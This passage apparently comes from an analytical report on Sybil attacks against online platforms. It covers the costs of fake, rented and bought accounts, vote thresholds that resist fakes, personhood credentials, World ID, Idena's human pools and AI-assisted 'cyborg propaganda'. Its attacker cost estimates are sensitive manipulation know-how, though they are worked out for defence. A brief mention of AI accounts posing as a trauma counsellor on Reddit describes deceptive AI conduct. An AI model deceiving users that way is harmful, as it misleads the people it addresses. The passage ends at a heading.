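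X's data of June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters. An operator would have to add about 61,000 accounts to make up 5% of all raters, or about 288,000 to make up 20%. At ten cents each, these would cost roughly $6,100 and $29,000, not counting what it takes to get them accepted as raters and give them convincing records. An operator interested in one note may need far fewer. Notes had an average of 71 ratings, so adding 71 accounts, for about $7, could supply half the ratings on a typical note. The simulation spread its saboteurs' ratings across many notes and did not test concentrated attacks. It also relied on assumptions about how real raters think, so its thresholds are better evidence that the weakness exists than of exactly where it begins.

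Since July 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which have to pass the same human rating as everyone else's. The rule is neutral because a good note helps readers whoever wrote it. But ratings are already scarce, and if AI doubled the number of notes while the number of ratings stayed the same, the average would fall from 71 ratings per note to about 36. The rating requirement also assumes that people control the rating accounts, which X can't be sure of. Truong and colleagues warn that using language models to help write notes might make the system more vulnerable to coordinated raters.

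### Votes that tolerate a known share of fakes

A community that votes on changes to its own rules can protect itself more simply, by making change harder. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, start from an estimate that a share *σ* of the votes is fake. In the worst case, every fake voter supports the proposal. For a majority of the genuine voters to support it as well, the total in favour must exceed

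*σ* + (1 − *σ*)/2 = 1/2 + *σ*/2.

If 100 of 1,000 votes are fake, a proposal needs more than 550 votes to pass. At least 451 of those must come from the 900 genuine voters, a majority. Fake votes therefore can't force through a change that most genuine voters oppose.

The fakes can vote against a change too, and the higher threshold then makes it harder for genuine voters to get what they want.

| Fake share of votes | Votes needed to change anything | Genuine support needed if all fakes oppose |
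|---|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 93% |
| One third | over 67% | impossible |

From one third upwards, an operator can veto every change, even if all genuine voters want it.

Low turnout makes the problem worse, because people who abstain may disagree with those who vote. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) prove that no rule can guarantee both protection from fake voters and the ability to make changes unless three times the fake share plus twice the abstaining share is less than 1. Both shares are fractions of all eligible and fake voters combined. If 10% are fake, the guarantee requires that fewer than 35% abstain. In a city budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part, so the guarantee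 would have been impossible even with no fake voters.

If abstainers hold the same views as voters, the limit returns to one third of the votes cast. With 4,800 genuine voters in Cambridge, 2,400 fake accounts would have been enough for a veto. On a platform protected only by a phone check, that many accounts would cost about $620, at 26 cents each.

The threshold also depends on a good estimate of *σ*. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. AI can now produce convincing profiles, so a platform would need stronger checks. An operator could also add fake accounts after the sample is checked, making the estimate too low. If a community sets the threshold for 10% fake accounts but has 20%, a proposal can pass with the support of only 44% of genuine voters.

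Favouring the status quo makes sense for a forum's constitution or the rules on who can ban members. It does little to help rank new posts, which have no existing order to preserve. It also entrenches any unfairness in the present rules.

### Inferred viewpoints and unheard minorities

Bridging systems infer people's opinions, although they don't require a passport or payment. X publishes the ratings and the code, so anyone can calculate a viewpoint score for each rater. An alias protects a rater only until someone links it to a person, which a long record of ratings may make easier. In a country that punishes dissent, a score that marks someone as a government critic could be more dangerous than a phone number. Keeping the ratings secret would reduce this risk, but outsiders could no longer check for manipulation or use realistic data in studies like the one by Truong and colleagues.

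The single viewpoint number also leaves people out. It may capture a country's main political divide, but Truong and colleagues point out that bias can also follow race, gender, age or social class. Suppose a false rumour spreads about a small religious group. Its members know it is false and rate a correction as helpful, but the correction fails because people in both large political camps believe the rumour or don't care. Worse, a misleading note about the group could pass because both camps rate it as helpful, even if every member of the group objects.

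More viewpoint numbers could represent such groups better, but the software would need more ratings to estimate them and would reveal more about each rater. The platform would also have to decide which groups must agree on a note. If every small group had to approve, an operator could invent a group and use it to block notes. A platform can limit the damage by using cross-group agreement to decide which notes or posts to promote, and leaving reports of threats and harassment to moderators, who can act on a complaint from one person.

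## Spaces limited to verified people

If every account on a forum belonged to a different person, the forum could count votes in the ordinary way and would not need to infer anyone's viewpoint. A space limited to verified people tries to create that situation. How well it works depends on what the check establishes, because companies use "verified human" for four different claims:

- A person was present when the account passed the check.
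- That person has no other account here.
- Somebody knows the person's legal identity.
- A person wrote the words that the account posts.

One claim can be true without the others. A man who passes a face scan for 40 accounts was present every time, but the accounts do not belong to 40 different people. Uniqueness is the most important claim for preventing a Sybil attack.

| Method | Person present | Only account here | Legal identity known | Wrote the words |
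|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Probably | No | No | No |
| Liveness check | Yes, unless AI fools it | No | No | No |
| Identity document shown to the platform | Only with a live face check | If the platform compares documents | Yes | No |
| Iris scan | At enrolment | Yes, if the matching works | No | No |
| State-issued identity data, through an issuer | At enrolment | Possible | To the state, not the site | No |

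A passkey is a login key stored on a phone or computer or in a password manager. Its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit uses passkeys to check suspicious accounts but admits that they don't prove individuality, only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person can create a separate passkey for each of 100 accounts.

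*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a liveness check as a test of whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor and not, for example, to a photograph. The check doesn't test whether the same person passed yesterday under another name. To find out, a platform would have to store everyone's face and search the collection. If an operator pays someone $5 an hour to pass liveness checks, and each takes 30 seconds, the checks cost about four cents per account, less than a sixth of the average price of passing a phone check in the United States.

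Iris scans and state records can support uniqueness because an organisation compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. No method in the table supports the last claim, since anyone can pass a check and then paste in text from a chatbot. Reddit doesn't try to prevent this. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, calls AI writing "annoying" but says the company currently aims to ensure that a live human is behind each account, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

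### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could prove uniqueness without giving their names. An issuer, which could be a government or another trusted organisation, would give each person at most one personhood credential, a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a person. The idea relies on Adler and colleagues' claim that AI can neither pass as a person in the physical world nor break the best cryptography.

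A typical design works like this:

1. A person shows the issuer some evidence that began with an offline check, such as a passport.
2. The issuer confirms that it has not given this person a credential before.
3. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
4. When the person joins a site, the phone computes a code from the secret and the site's name. It sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a secret the issuer signed but reveals neither the secret nor the signature.
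5. The site looks for the code among its existing accounts. If it finds a match, the person already has an account there.

Suppose, as an example of how the code can work, that the forum's public number is 5 and a shop's is 7. The phone raises the site's number to the power of the user's secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Ann's secret is 6, so her code is 8 at the forum (the remainder from 5⁶, or 15,625) and 4 at the shop (the remainder from 7⁶, or 117,649). If Ann tries to open a second forum account, her phone has to produce 8 again, since the proof would fail for any other number. Ben, whose secret is 9, gets 11 at the forum.

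Real systems use numbers so large that in practice nobody can work back from a code to the secret, or tell that the forum's 8 and the shop's 4 belong to the same person. A site that allows each person three accounts can use serial numbers, as ARC does, to give Ann three codes with no visible connection.

The code also makes bans effective. If the forum bans 8, Ann can't return with the same credential, so she has the kind of permanent pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted. But Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular rechecks, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. If Ann got a new secret every year, her ban would lapse, and she could vote twice in a poll that was open when the secret changed. Renewal therefore has to keep the same secret, or the site has to accept that bans expire.

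Uniqueness would have mattered in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules and, according to Adler and colleagues, received nearly 18 million generated by bots. With a limit of one comment per credential, the senders would have needed a different person for almost every comment. However, the credential protects privacy only in its own use, so websites can still track people through their browsers.

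Adler and colleagues want several credential issuers. A single worldwide issuer could shut someone out of every verified space at once, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. But if people could collect unlimited credentials, they could open unlimited accounts. If each issuer gives each person only one credential, a person can open at most five accounts on a forum that accepts five issuers, and an operator who wants 1,000 accounts there needs at least 200 people.

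### The Clear Human Web

Enrolling people is the main expense of any such system. Porcelli's Clear Human Web (version of 31 October 2026) avoids this expense by relying on European Union states, which already keep a record of each resident. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official identity data, by December 2026. The state must issue data that are unique to each person within that country.

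A website can't simply ask visitors for these data. Sites could recognise the same data on each visit and connect a person's activity, and every site that asks a wallet for anything has to register first. Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallets and the websites:

1. Once per period, perhaps a month, the wallet proves to the issuer that it holds valid identity data. It gives no name, only a pseudonym that it has created for this issuer.
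2. The issuer signs *k* tokens for that pseudonym, blindly, as in Privacy Pass, so it can't recognise them later.
3. The browser spends one token at each site it visits. The site accepts each token only once and opens a session of limited length.

Porcelli defines the Clear Human Web by five properties:

- A person vouches for every visit, and also for every site.
- No site, issuer or state learns from the system who reads what.
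- Nobody can link two visits by the same person.
- A person can appear as at most *k* visitors on one site in each period.
- A person may let a program act within that quota.

Ideally *k* would be 1, but in the version that sites could start building now, it has to be much larger, because each person's tokens have to cover their visits to every site. Someone who opens ten sites a day for 30 days needs 300 tokens, unless they reuse tokens at different sites and let those sites connect the visits. They could also use all 300 at one site, and if that site ran a poll with one vote per token, they could cast 300 votes.

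People can get more than 300 tokens, because current wallet designs let them delete the pseudonym the issuer knows and create another, which brings another 300. A banned visitor can also return at once with the next token, because the site can't tell that it is the same person. Porcelli accepts that comments, edits and votes need a separate code for each person at each site, like Ann's 8. The present version therefore suits publishers who want to keep undeclared programs from reading their pages, but it would not protect a forum's votes.

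| Missing piece | What it would add | State of the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One pseudonym per person at the issuer | A real limit of *k* per person | EU wallet designers require it, but the current design doesn't support it |
| A proof of holding identity data that reveals nothing else | The issuer would no longer see data it could recognise | Phones can make similar proofs in under a second, but the published method reveals at least one detail |
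| A code for each site inside that proof | *k* = 1, and bans that last a whole period | The EU's specifications leave it out |

The order matters because the second piece without the third would remove the quota. An issuer that can't recognise people can't count how many tokens it has given each of them.

Until these pieces exist, the issuer knows when each pseudonym asks for tokens. If the state runs the issuer, it can match this data against its own records to find out who holds tokens, though not where they use them. Network addresses can still link a person's visits, as on the ordinary web, unless the person uses Tor.

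### Enrolment without a state or a scanner

Communities can also check for themselves that nobody joins twice. Organisers can hold gatherings in many towns at the same hour and give one credential to each person who comes, since nobody can be in two places at once. This needs no documents, but it shuts out people who are ill, at work or far from a venue, and a dishonest organiser can report people who never came. Idena, a cryptocurrency network, replaced the venue with online tests that everyone took at the same time. A web of trust such as Duniter's, where five members certify each newcomer, doesn't require travel but depends on members to refuse anyone who applies twice. These methods are practical for a few thousand people but much harder to run for a billion.

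### World ID

World ID, the best-known commercial system, photographs a person's irises with a device called an Orb. Software converts the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person gets a credential on their phone. The phone then gives each site a zero-knowledge proof and a different code, as Ann's phone does.

The comparison has to be extremely accurate, and an error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone can be far too high for enrolling a country. Suppose two different people's irises match by accident once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer compared with 18 million others then has about a 1.8% chance of being falsely matched and turned away. At one in a trillion, the chance falls to about 0.002%.

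World says it has verified about 18 million people. Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder are among the services adding World ID, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). In October 2026 World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). It also released an identity app in more than 150 countries. The app handles three kinds of proof, but people still have to visit an Orb to get the one called Proof of Human (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). Downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many unique people World has verified.

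World has scanned and verified 18 million people, while Reddit alone had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. Even if all the people World has verified used Reddit every day, they would make up only 15% of that total, and a rule requiring World ID would shut out the other 85%. Large platforms therefore can't yet require World ID, though they can offer it as one option.

These figures measure adoption, not whether Tinder has fewer fake profiles or Zoom fewer impostors. People who volunteer for verification are probably more honest to begin with, so a good test would compare scam reports in places where Tinder introduced the option early and places where it came later, rather than comparing verified and unverified users. World and its partners do not appear to have published such a test.

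### Checks that begin with suspicion

Reddit and X verify only accounts that their software has flagged as possibly automated. On 25 March 2026 Reddit announced that accounts showing signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, might have to confirm that a person runs them. Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition, and named World ID as another possibility. It wants to use government ID only where the law requires it. Accounts that fail may face restrictions, while permitted bots get an "App" label.

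X added a similar check in October 2026. The company says "unusual or automated-looking activity" can trigger it, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). According to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026), users can send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X plans to let them wave a hand at the camera instead. A hand wave reveals less than a face, but it would also be less useful if X wanted to find one person behind many accounts.

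Both checks begin with a detector, so they can't catch an AI account that the detector misses. In the example near the start, a platform with a million accounts flagged 45,000 AI accounts and 19,000 people, and missed 5,000 AI accounts. A human check mainly helps the 19,000 people. If 95% of them pass, the number who wrongly lose their accounts falls to 950. The platform can then use a detector that flags more accounts of both kinds. But operators can also keep some of the 45,000 AI accounts by paying someone about four cents per account to pass the check.

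Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the University of Zurich's AI accounts on r/changemyview would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher controlled each one. This is probably true of passkeys, since one researcher could have used them to verify many accounts. A uniqueness check would have limited each researcher to one account, but the AI could still have used that account to pose as a trauma counsellor.

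Ordinary users can still be wrongly suspected of being bots. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a woman who said Instagram had wrongly flagged her as a bot and kept her account closed even after she sent videos of herself. Reddit also uses reports from its users as a signal, so hostile users could try to trigger checks on people with unpopular opinions.

The results that the two companies have reported come from detection, not from these checks:

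- Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, but PPC Land points out that this work long predates the March announcement.
- In July 2026 Reddit said that new systems based on language models were preventing 23 million views of spam a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026).
- X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts the same month, as The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports, more than two months before it announced the liveness check.

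Neither company appears to have said how many accounts it has asked to verify, how many passed, or how many of those later turned out to be run by AI. The last figure would be the most useful, because a high pass rate alone could mean either that the detector flags too many accounts run by people or that operators of AI accounts can easily pass the check.

Reddit also plans to make people log in before they can read. Huffman gave scraping and automated traffic as a key reason, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). The change would let Reddit limit how much each account can read, but having an account is weak evidence that the user is a person, since accounts can be bought. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about nine cents each in November 2026.

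### AI agents inside a person's quota

Suppose a forum admits only verified people and allows each of them 50 posts a day. Dana, who has one account, has an AI agent write all 50. The forum can't tell this from her credential, and the Clear Human Web permits it by design. She and the agent share one quota, so together they can post at most 50 times a day. But if 10,000 members do the same, the forum could receive 500,000 AI-written posts a day.

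Whether that is a problem depends on what the space is for. On a marketplace, it may not matter who writes the listings as long as one person can't pose as fifty sellers. It probably does matter on the forum for bereaved parents. To enforce a ban on undisclosed AI writing among its verified members, the forum still has to look for signs of automation, such as an account that answers at every hour of the day. Adler and colleagues reach the same conclusion about dating sites. But verification makes the penalty more effective, because Dana can't open a new account after being banned.

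Agents can also use their owner's credential openly. Adler and colleagues describe a buyer who sends several agents to an online auction, each posing as a separate bidder, to make low offers until the seller underestimates what the item is worth. If every agent had to present a code from its owner's credential, the auction site could tell that the offers came from one person without learning who that person was. The site could also suspend the owner when an agent broke the rules.

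Adler and colleagues think this could work even if verification were voluntary. Honest owners would verify their agents to earn trust, and people would become wary of unverified agents. That reasoning holds only if nearly every honest owner can get a credential. While most people don't have one, an unverified agent is much more likely to belong to an honest owner than to a fraudster, and treating it as suspect would punish that owner for lacking a document or living far from an Orb.

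### Extra credentials and invented people

Accepting several issuers keeps people from depending on one organisation, but it weakens the principle of one person, one vote. Suppose a forum accepts four issuers, and 300 members each have a credential from one of them. Eighty other people who have enrolled with all four can outvote them by 320 to 300. Porcelli's limit also adds up across issuers, so if a site accepts issuers with quotas *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, one person can appear as up to *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … visitors.

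A forum can accept credentials from a single issuer for important votes and from several for ordinary posting. People who haven't enrolled with that single issuer then lose their vote or have to give their details to an organisation they had chosen to avoid. Even with one type of credential, someone entitled to identity data from two EU countries might be counted twice, because the data are unique only within each member state.

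A dishonest state is harder to deal with, because it can issue credentials to people who don't exist. Imagine a country of 10 million where 4 million people have enrolled, and its intelligence service adds 100,000 invented citizens. The published total would rise by only 2.5% and stay far below the population, so the increase wouldn't look suspicious. But 100,000 accounts could win any vote on a forum with 5,000 members. Their proofs would all be valid, because cryptography can confirm that the issuer signed a credential but not that the issuer was honest. For a government, this could be much cheaper than buying accounts.

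Adler and colleagues suggest independent audits of issuers, which would help only if the auditors could check enrolments against real people. A site that suspects an issuer can stop accepting its credentials, but that also excludes the country's 4 million real credential holders. A less drastic rule would limit the share of any vote that can come from one issuer. The site would then have to know who issued each credential, which may reveal the voter's country. Porcelli regards this as a privacy leak and points to research on hiding the issuer. A platform that uses those methods protects its users' privacy but can't limit one state's share of the vote.

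### Hijacked accounts

A check when someone joins doesn't show who is using the account a year later. A hijacked account can do more harm if it is marked as verified, because readers have more reason to trust it. If the platform rechecks everyone every 90 days, a thief who takes over an account at a random moment has an average of 45 days before the next check. Daily checks would reduce that to half a day, but at 20 seconds each, they would take every honest user about two hours a year. It makes more sense to check again when an account does something unusual, such as changing its password and then messaging hundreds of strangers.

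The new check also has to confirm that the user is the same person as before. A thief can pass a liveness check with their own face, and Face ID on the thief's phone will recognise the thief. A personhood credential prevents this if the thief has stolen only Ann's password. The thief can't produce her code for the forum, 8, but Ann can, so she can reclaim her account without giving her name.

If the thief has Ann's unlocked phone, or has installed a program that controls it, they can produce the code as easily as she can. She then has to ask the issuer to cancel the credential. The issuer can't warn the forum or the shop, because the design prevents it from knowing where she has accounts, so she has to contact each of them herself.

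## Verified people who rent out or lend their accounts

Unlike the owner of a hijacked account, who wants it back, someone who has rented out their account will help the operator keep it. They enrolled honestly, hold only one account and can show their face whenever the platform asks.

Giving every verified person one vote on a forum works as intended only if each account represents its owner's views. An owner can undermine this by selling their credential in a one-time sale. They can also rent out the account, continuing to pass the checks while someone else controls or directs it, usually for pay. Researchers call this arrangement puppeteering if the owner barely knows what the account does. Supporters of a cause may lend their accounts for free.

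Limiting each person to one account still helps in all these cases, because an operator who wants 10,000 accounts has to find 10,000 people. The level of protection depends on how many people will agree and at what price.

### What happened at Idena

The fullest evidence comes from Idena, the cryptocurrency network that checked its members with online tests. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena was meant to give every person one account, one vote and an equal share of newly created coins.

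Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, one of which told a coherent story. Members made the puzzles themselves, so there was no fixed set for a program to learn. Because everyone took the test at once, anecdotal estimates suggest one person could manage at most two accounts, or very rarely three. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create accounts during the period they studied, but today's AI might well solve the same puzzles.

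Idena also tried to prevent members from selling accounts. It locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so ended the account's verified status. Buying an account was risky because the seller could take the buyer's money, withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with an unverified account. A buyer would also have had to pass the puzzles at every later session.

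Operators instead paid people to attend Idena's verification sessions. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, and altered versions of Idena's software appeared that hid the secret key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to attend the sessions or recruit others. Idena put warnings on the puzzle pages, but the pools kept growing.

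In March 2021 Idena made pools visible by letting members delegate their accounts to them. This also made pools more profitable, because a pool now needed only one computer for all its accounts. Suppose an account earns $14 a session, its owner gets $1 of that, and running a computer costs $2. With a separate computer for each account, a pool of 500 accounts would make 500 × ($14 − $1 − $2) = $5,500 a session. With one shared computer, it would make 500 × ($14 − $1) − $2 = $6,498.

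The share of the network's accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022, while the share outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. By then, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of all entities, controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts.

The pools had much less power over votes, because Idena gave each pool only one vote. Pools of more than 15 accounts held about 2.4% of the votes, and people outside pools held about 89%. Operators could have withdrawn their accounts from the pools and, after three more sessions, voted with each one separately. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw none do this, and think operators valued the savings from pooling more than the extra votes. An operator on a social platform wants influence, so it would have a strong reason to keep its accounts separate.

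### How the researchers inferred control

Idena's blockchain records payments publicly, but it can't show who sits at the keyboard. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator had its members' secret keys:

- Accounts joined or left a pool at the same moment, or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator money they had earned before joining, when the operator had done nothing for them.
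- The operator collected the locked stake when an account closed.
- The operator kept the rewards instead of passing them on.

All 31 pools showed these signs, with minor exceptions. Payments between pools suggested that some shared an owner, which reduced the count to 23 entities.

Holding someone's key doesn't prove that the person is a puppet, because an informed member might hand it over to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely on such a scale, since they found no advertisements for a key-keeping service and no customer complaints about missing payments. Two operators, who together held about 14% of accounts, confirmed that they paid people to attend. An Egyptian operator supplied footage of children taking part, though it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

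The 40% figure could be too low because it leaves out 84 pools of intermediate size, which held another 21.5% of accounts, and any operator who kept accounts outside the pools. It could also overstate how many people were puppets, because the researchers could not see cash payments or what members had agreed to. The evidence that a few operators controlled many accounts is much stronger than the evidence about what the account owners understood.

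Mikhail Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Paula Berman hold its currency. Puja Ohlhaver holds none and was not paid for the work. Nikulin's and Berman's ties to Idena are a reason for caution about the claim that the puzzles kept bots out and about the paper's case for Idena's later redesign. They cast less doubt on the main finding, because it is embarrassing for Idena.

Idena is an imperfect guide to social platforms because it paid people to have accounts. An operator who rented an account could cover the rent from what the account earned. An account on an ordinary forum earns nothing, so the campaign has to be worth the rent. The 40% share is therefore a poor forecast for a forum, though it is more relevant to a platform that pays its members.

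In other respects, renting would be easier on a social platform. Idena required members to return every few weeks, while many platforms verify a person only once. Someone who never uses a platform also loses nothing by renting out their account there. A regular user risks being banned from a platform they value, so they would probably want more money.

### What 10,000 rented accounts would cost

Idena's figures give a rough idea of what renting an account costs. A session took up to half an hour. Median hourly earnings were about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators confirmed paying people. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the usual reward at $2 to $14 a session, with a median of $14 between January 2020 and May 2022. An operator that paid out the whole reward would have made no profit, so the reward is a high estimate of the rent.

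The table assumes that a platform checks everyone every two weeks, that 10,000 people rent out one account each, and that all of them stay for a year.

| Basis for the rent | Per session | 10,000 accounts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour at the Indonesian median | $0.36 | $94,000 |
| Half an hour at the Russian median | $1.09 | $283,000 |
| Low Idena reward | $2 | $520,000 |
| Median Idena reward | $14 | $3.64 million |

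The well-funded operator in the earlier budget spent about $17,000 on unverified accounts and $201,000 in total. Renting accounts instead would bring the total to between $277,000 and $3.8 million. The operator would also need recruiters. If each managed 500 people and was paid an assumed $10,000 a year, twenty recruiters would add $200,000, which is more than the rent in the cheapest case.

Bans would hurt this operator much more than one with unverified accounts. If the platform removed half the accounts every five weeks, the operator would need about 60,000 accounts over the year. If bans were permanent, the operator would need a different person for each account, and finding that many people might be harder than paying them. Verification therefore works best with detection and lasting bans.

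A single vote is far cheaper to buy. To match 300 honest voters, an operator could hire 300 verified people once at $2 each, for $600. The same number of phone-verified accounts would cost $78, so requiring verified people makes the attack about eight times as expensive, but an ordinary business could still afford it.

### Verified accounts for sale

A credential is easier to sell outright if it works without its owner after sign-up. In May 2023, people in China were reported to be buying World IDs from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. Gizmodo, citing the Chinese outlet BlockBeats, reported prices starting at about $30. The company, then called Worldcoin, said it had found people "incentivized to sign up" for IDs that went to someone else's app (statement quoted by CoinDesk, reposted in Cryptonewz, 2023). The statement is good evidence that some transfers took place, because the company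 had no reason to invent them, but it doesn't show how many.

A newer allegation involves a much lower price. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT said World had a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot of accounts on offer for as little as $0.50. The screenshot doesn't show that anyone bought the accounts or that they worked. Which price is closer to the truth matters, because 10,000 World IDs would cost $300,000 at $30 each but $5,000 at 50 cents.

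The trade extends well beyond World. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* counted more than 100 domains newly registered in one month whose sites claimed to sell aged or already verified accounts for social media, email, cloud services and advertising networks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* also describes sales of accounts that have passed the identity checks financial companies use. Some of these sites may cheat their customers, so the number of domains is weak evidence of how many accounts are sold.

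### Supporters who post what they are told

An operator doesn't have to pay people who already agree with it. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many verified people post AI-written versions of a centrally chosen message from their own accounts:

1. An organiser, or an AI system watching public debate, chooses a message.
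2. A language model writes a different version for each supporter, imitating the way that person usually writes.
3. An app sends the versions out, and supporters approve and post them.
4. Software measures the response, and the organiser adjusts the next message.

When rented or borrowed accounts all belong to real people and no two posts match, a platform can check everyone's credentials and search for duplicate text without finding anything wrong.

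There is less evidence for this complete system than the description suggests. Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to spread political messages until 2022, is well documented, but it was an early version of the idea. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which two groups of outside researchers reviewed, reveal a system that profiles political targets and generates content. Kunst and colleagues link it to campaigns about Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. Their description of GoLaxy doesn't mention volunteers posting from their own accounts, which is the distinctive part of cyborg propaganda.

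The closest match is LogiVote, which writes a unique comment for each supporter to post. Investigative reporting found that its sellers marketed it to campaigners across the political spectrum and confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The reporter appears to be Rory White, a co-author of Kunst and colleagues' paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the reporting. For other products, such as Greenfly and SocialToaster, Kunst and colleagues rely on promotional material, which they treat as evidence of what the companies say they can do. They acknowledge that it is still unsettled whether such influence campaigns change opinions.

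Much of this resembles ordinary political organising. Suppose 5,000 tenants oppose a rent rise, and their union's app drafts a post for each of them. All 5,000 are real people who hold the view they express, so if they voted, it would be right to count 5,000 votes. The app helps those who write poorly or in a second language, and together the tenants may be heard over a landlord who can afford advertising. Kunst and colleagues add that dissidents could be safer if thousands of them posted at the same time.

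Readers could still draw a false conclusion from the posts. They may think that 5,000 people each cared enough to write, or came to the same view independently, when one organiser chose the subject, the argument and the hour. Kunst and colleagues would accept the case for empowerment if four conditions held:

- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who is behind a message, who pays for it and what it is for.
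- They can rewrite it substantially.
- The organiser is identifiable and has to meet the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

They argue that the commercial systems fail all four conditions. That is plausible, but they infer it from how the products work and make money, not from audits of the products in use. The tenants' union could meet all four.

Renting out an account and lending it for free can also overlap. Kunst and colleagues point to RentAHuman.ai, where AI systems direct and pay people to do tasks, and a campaign app could also offer rewards. A platform can't tell from a post whether the account's owner believes it, was paid for it, or both.

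### Repeated checks and credentials tied to a face

Rechecking account holders makes a purchased account less useful, because the buyer needs the seller to come back. It does much less to prevent renting. Even paying people to complete the daily checks considered earlier, which take about two hours a year, would cost an operator only about $4.40 per account at the Russian median wage, or $44,000 for 10,000 accounts. A million honest members would spend two million hours a year on the same checks. Unannounced checks with a ten-minute deadline would force people who rent out their accounts to be on call, but would also lock out anyone who was asleep or at work.

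Tying a credential to a device prevents someone from copying the credential to a thousand computers, but the owner can still hand over the device, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out. Lending is easier when a platform remembers a successful check. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a browser that stays marked as verified for 30 days, even if someone else uses it.

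Device binding can also fail when a site asks for more than one credential. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) demonstrates an attack on the design of the EU's identity wallet that passes off different people's credentials as one person's. A forum for verified doctors might then admit someone who combined their own identity with a friend's medical degree. The proposed remedy is an extra certificate confirming that both credentials belong to the same person. This stops people from pooling credentials, but a doctor could still rent out the whole account.

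A face or iris is harder to hand over. World's Deep Face, which Zoom has added to its meetings, compares the image from a person's original Orb scan with a live selfie and the meeting video, according to a company release on Business Wire. This should stop most buyers of World IDs from posing as the seller on a call, though the seller could still attend for a fee and read a script.

*BioBind* (2026) describes a credential that ties each login to a biometric check. The system has to keep every enrolled person's template so that nobody can enrol twice, and this collection only grows. Someone who needs a new template, for example because an injury has changed their face, would need a separate procedure, because the system would treat a second enrolment as a duplicate.

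Other changes to credentials make lending easier. World's newest version no longer ties an ID to one device, and Biometric Update reports that its recovery and key-replacement features are meant to protect people who lose a phone. But if sellers could use recovery to take their IDs back, buyers would have less reason to trust them. World also lets AI agents act for verified people, according to Biometric Update. A website may be unable to tell an owner's agent from an operator's, since both act with the owner's permission. *zk-X509* (2026) calls it an open problem to prevent voluntary sharing while preserving privacy.

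### Deposits that the renter could take

A platform can also make it risky for owners to share their keys. If every owner leaves a $50 deposit that anyone with the account's key can withdraw, an owner who rents out the account has to trust the operator with $50. Idena's stake worked in a similar way, and it seems to have discouraged sales.

The deposit didn't discourage renting, because many operators had set up the accounts and held the keys from the start, so the people solving the puzzles had no deposit of their own to protect. An operator could do the same elsewhere by paying 10,000 deposits of $50 itself, which would cost about $25,000 a year in lost interest. Its recruits might steal some of the deposits if they found the keys.

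### Credentials that a buyer cannot trust

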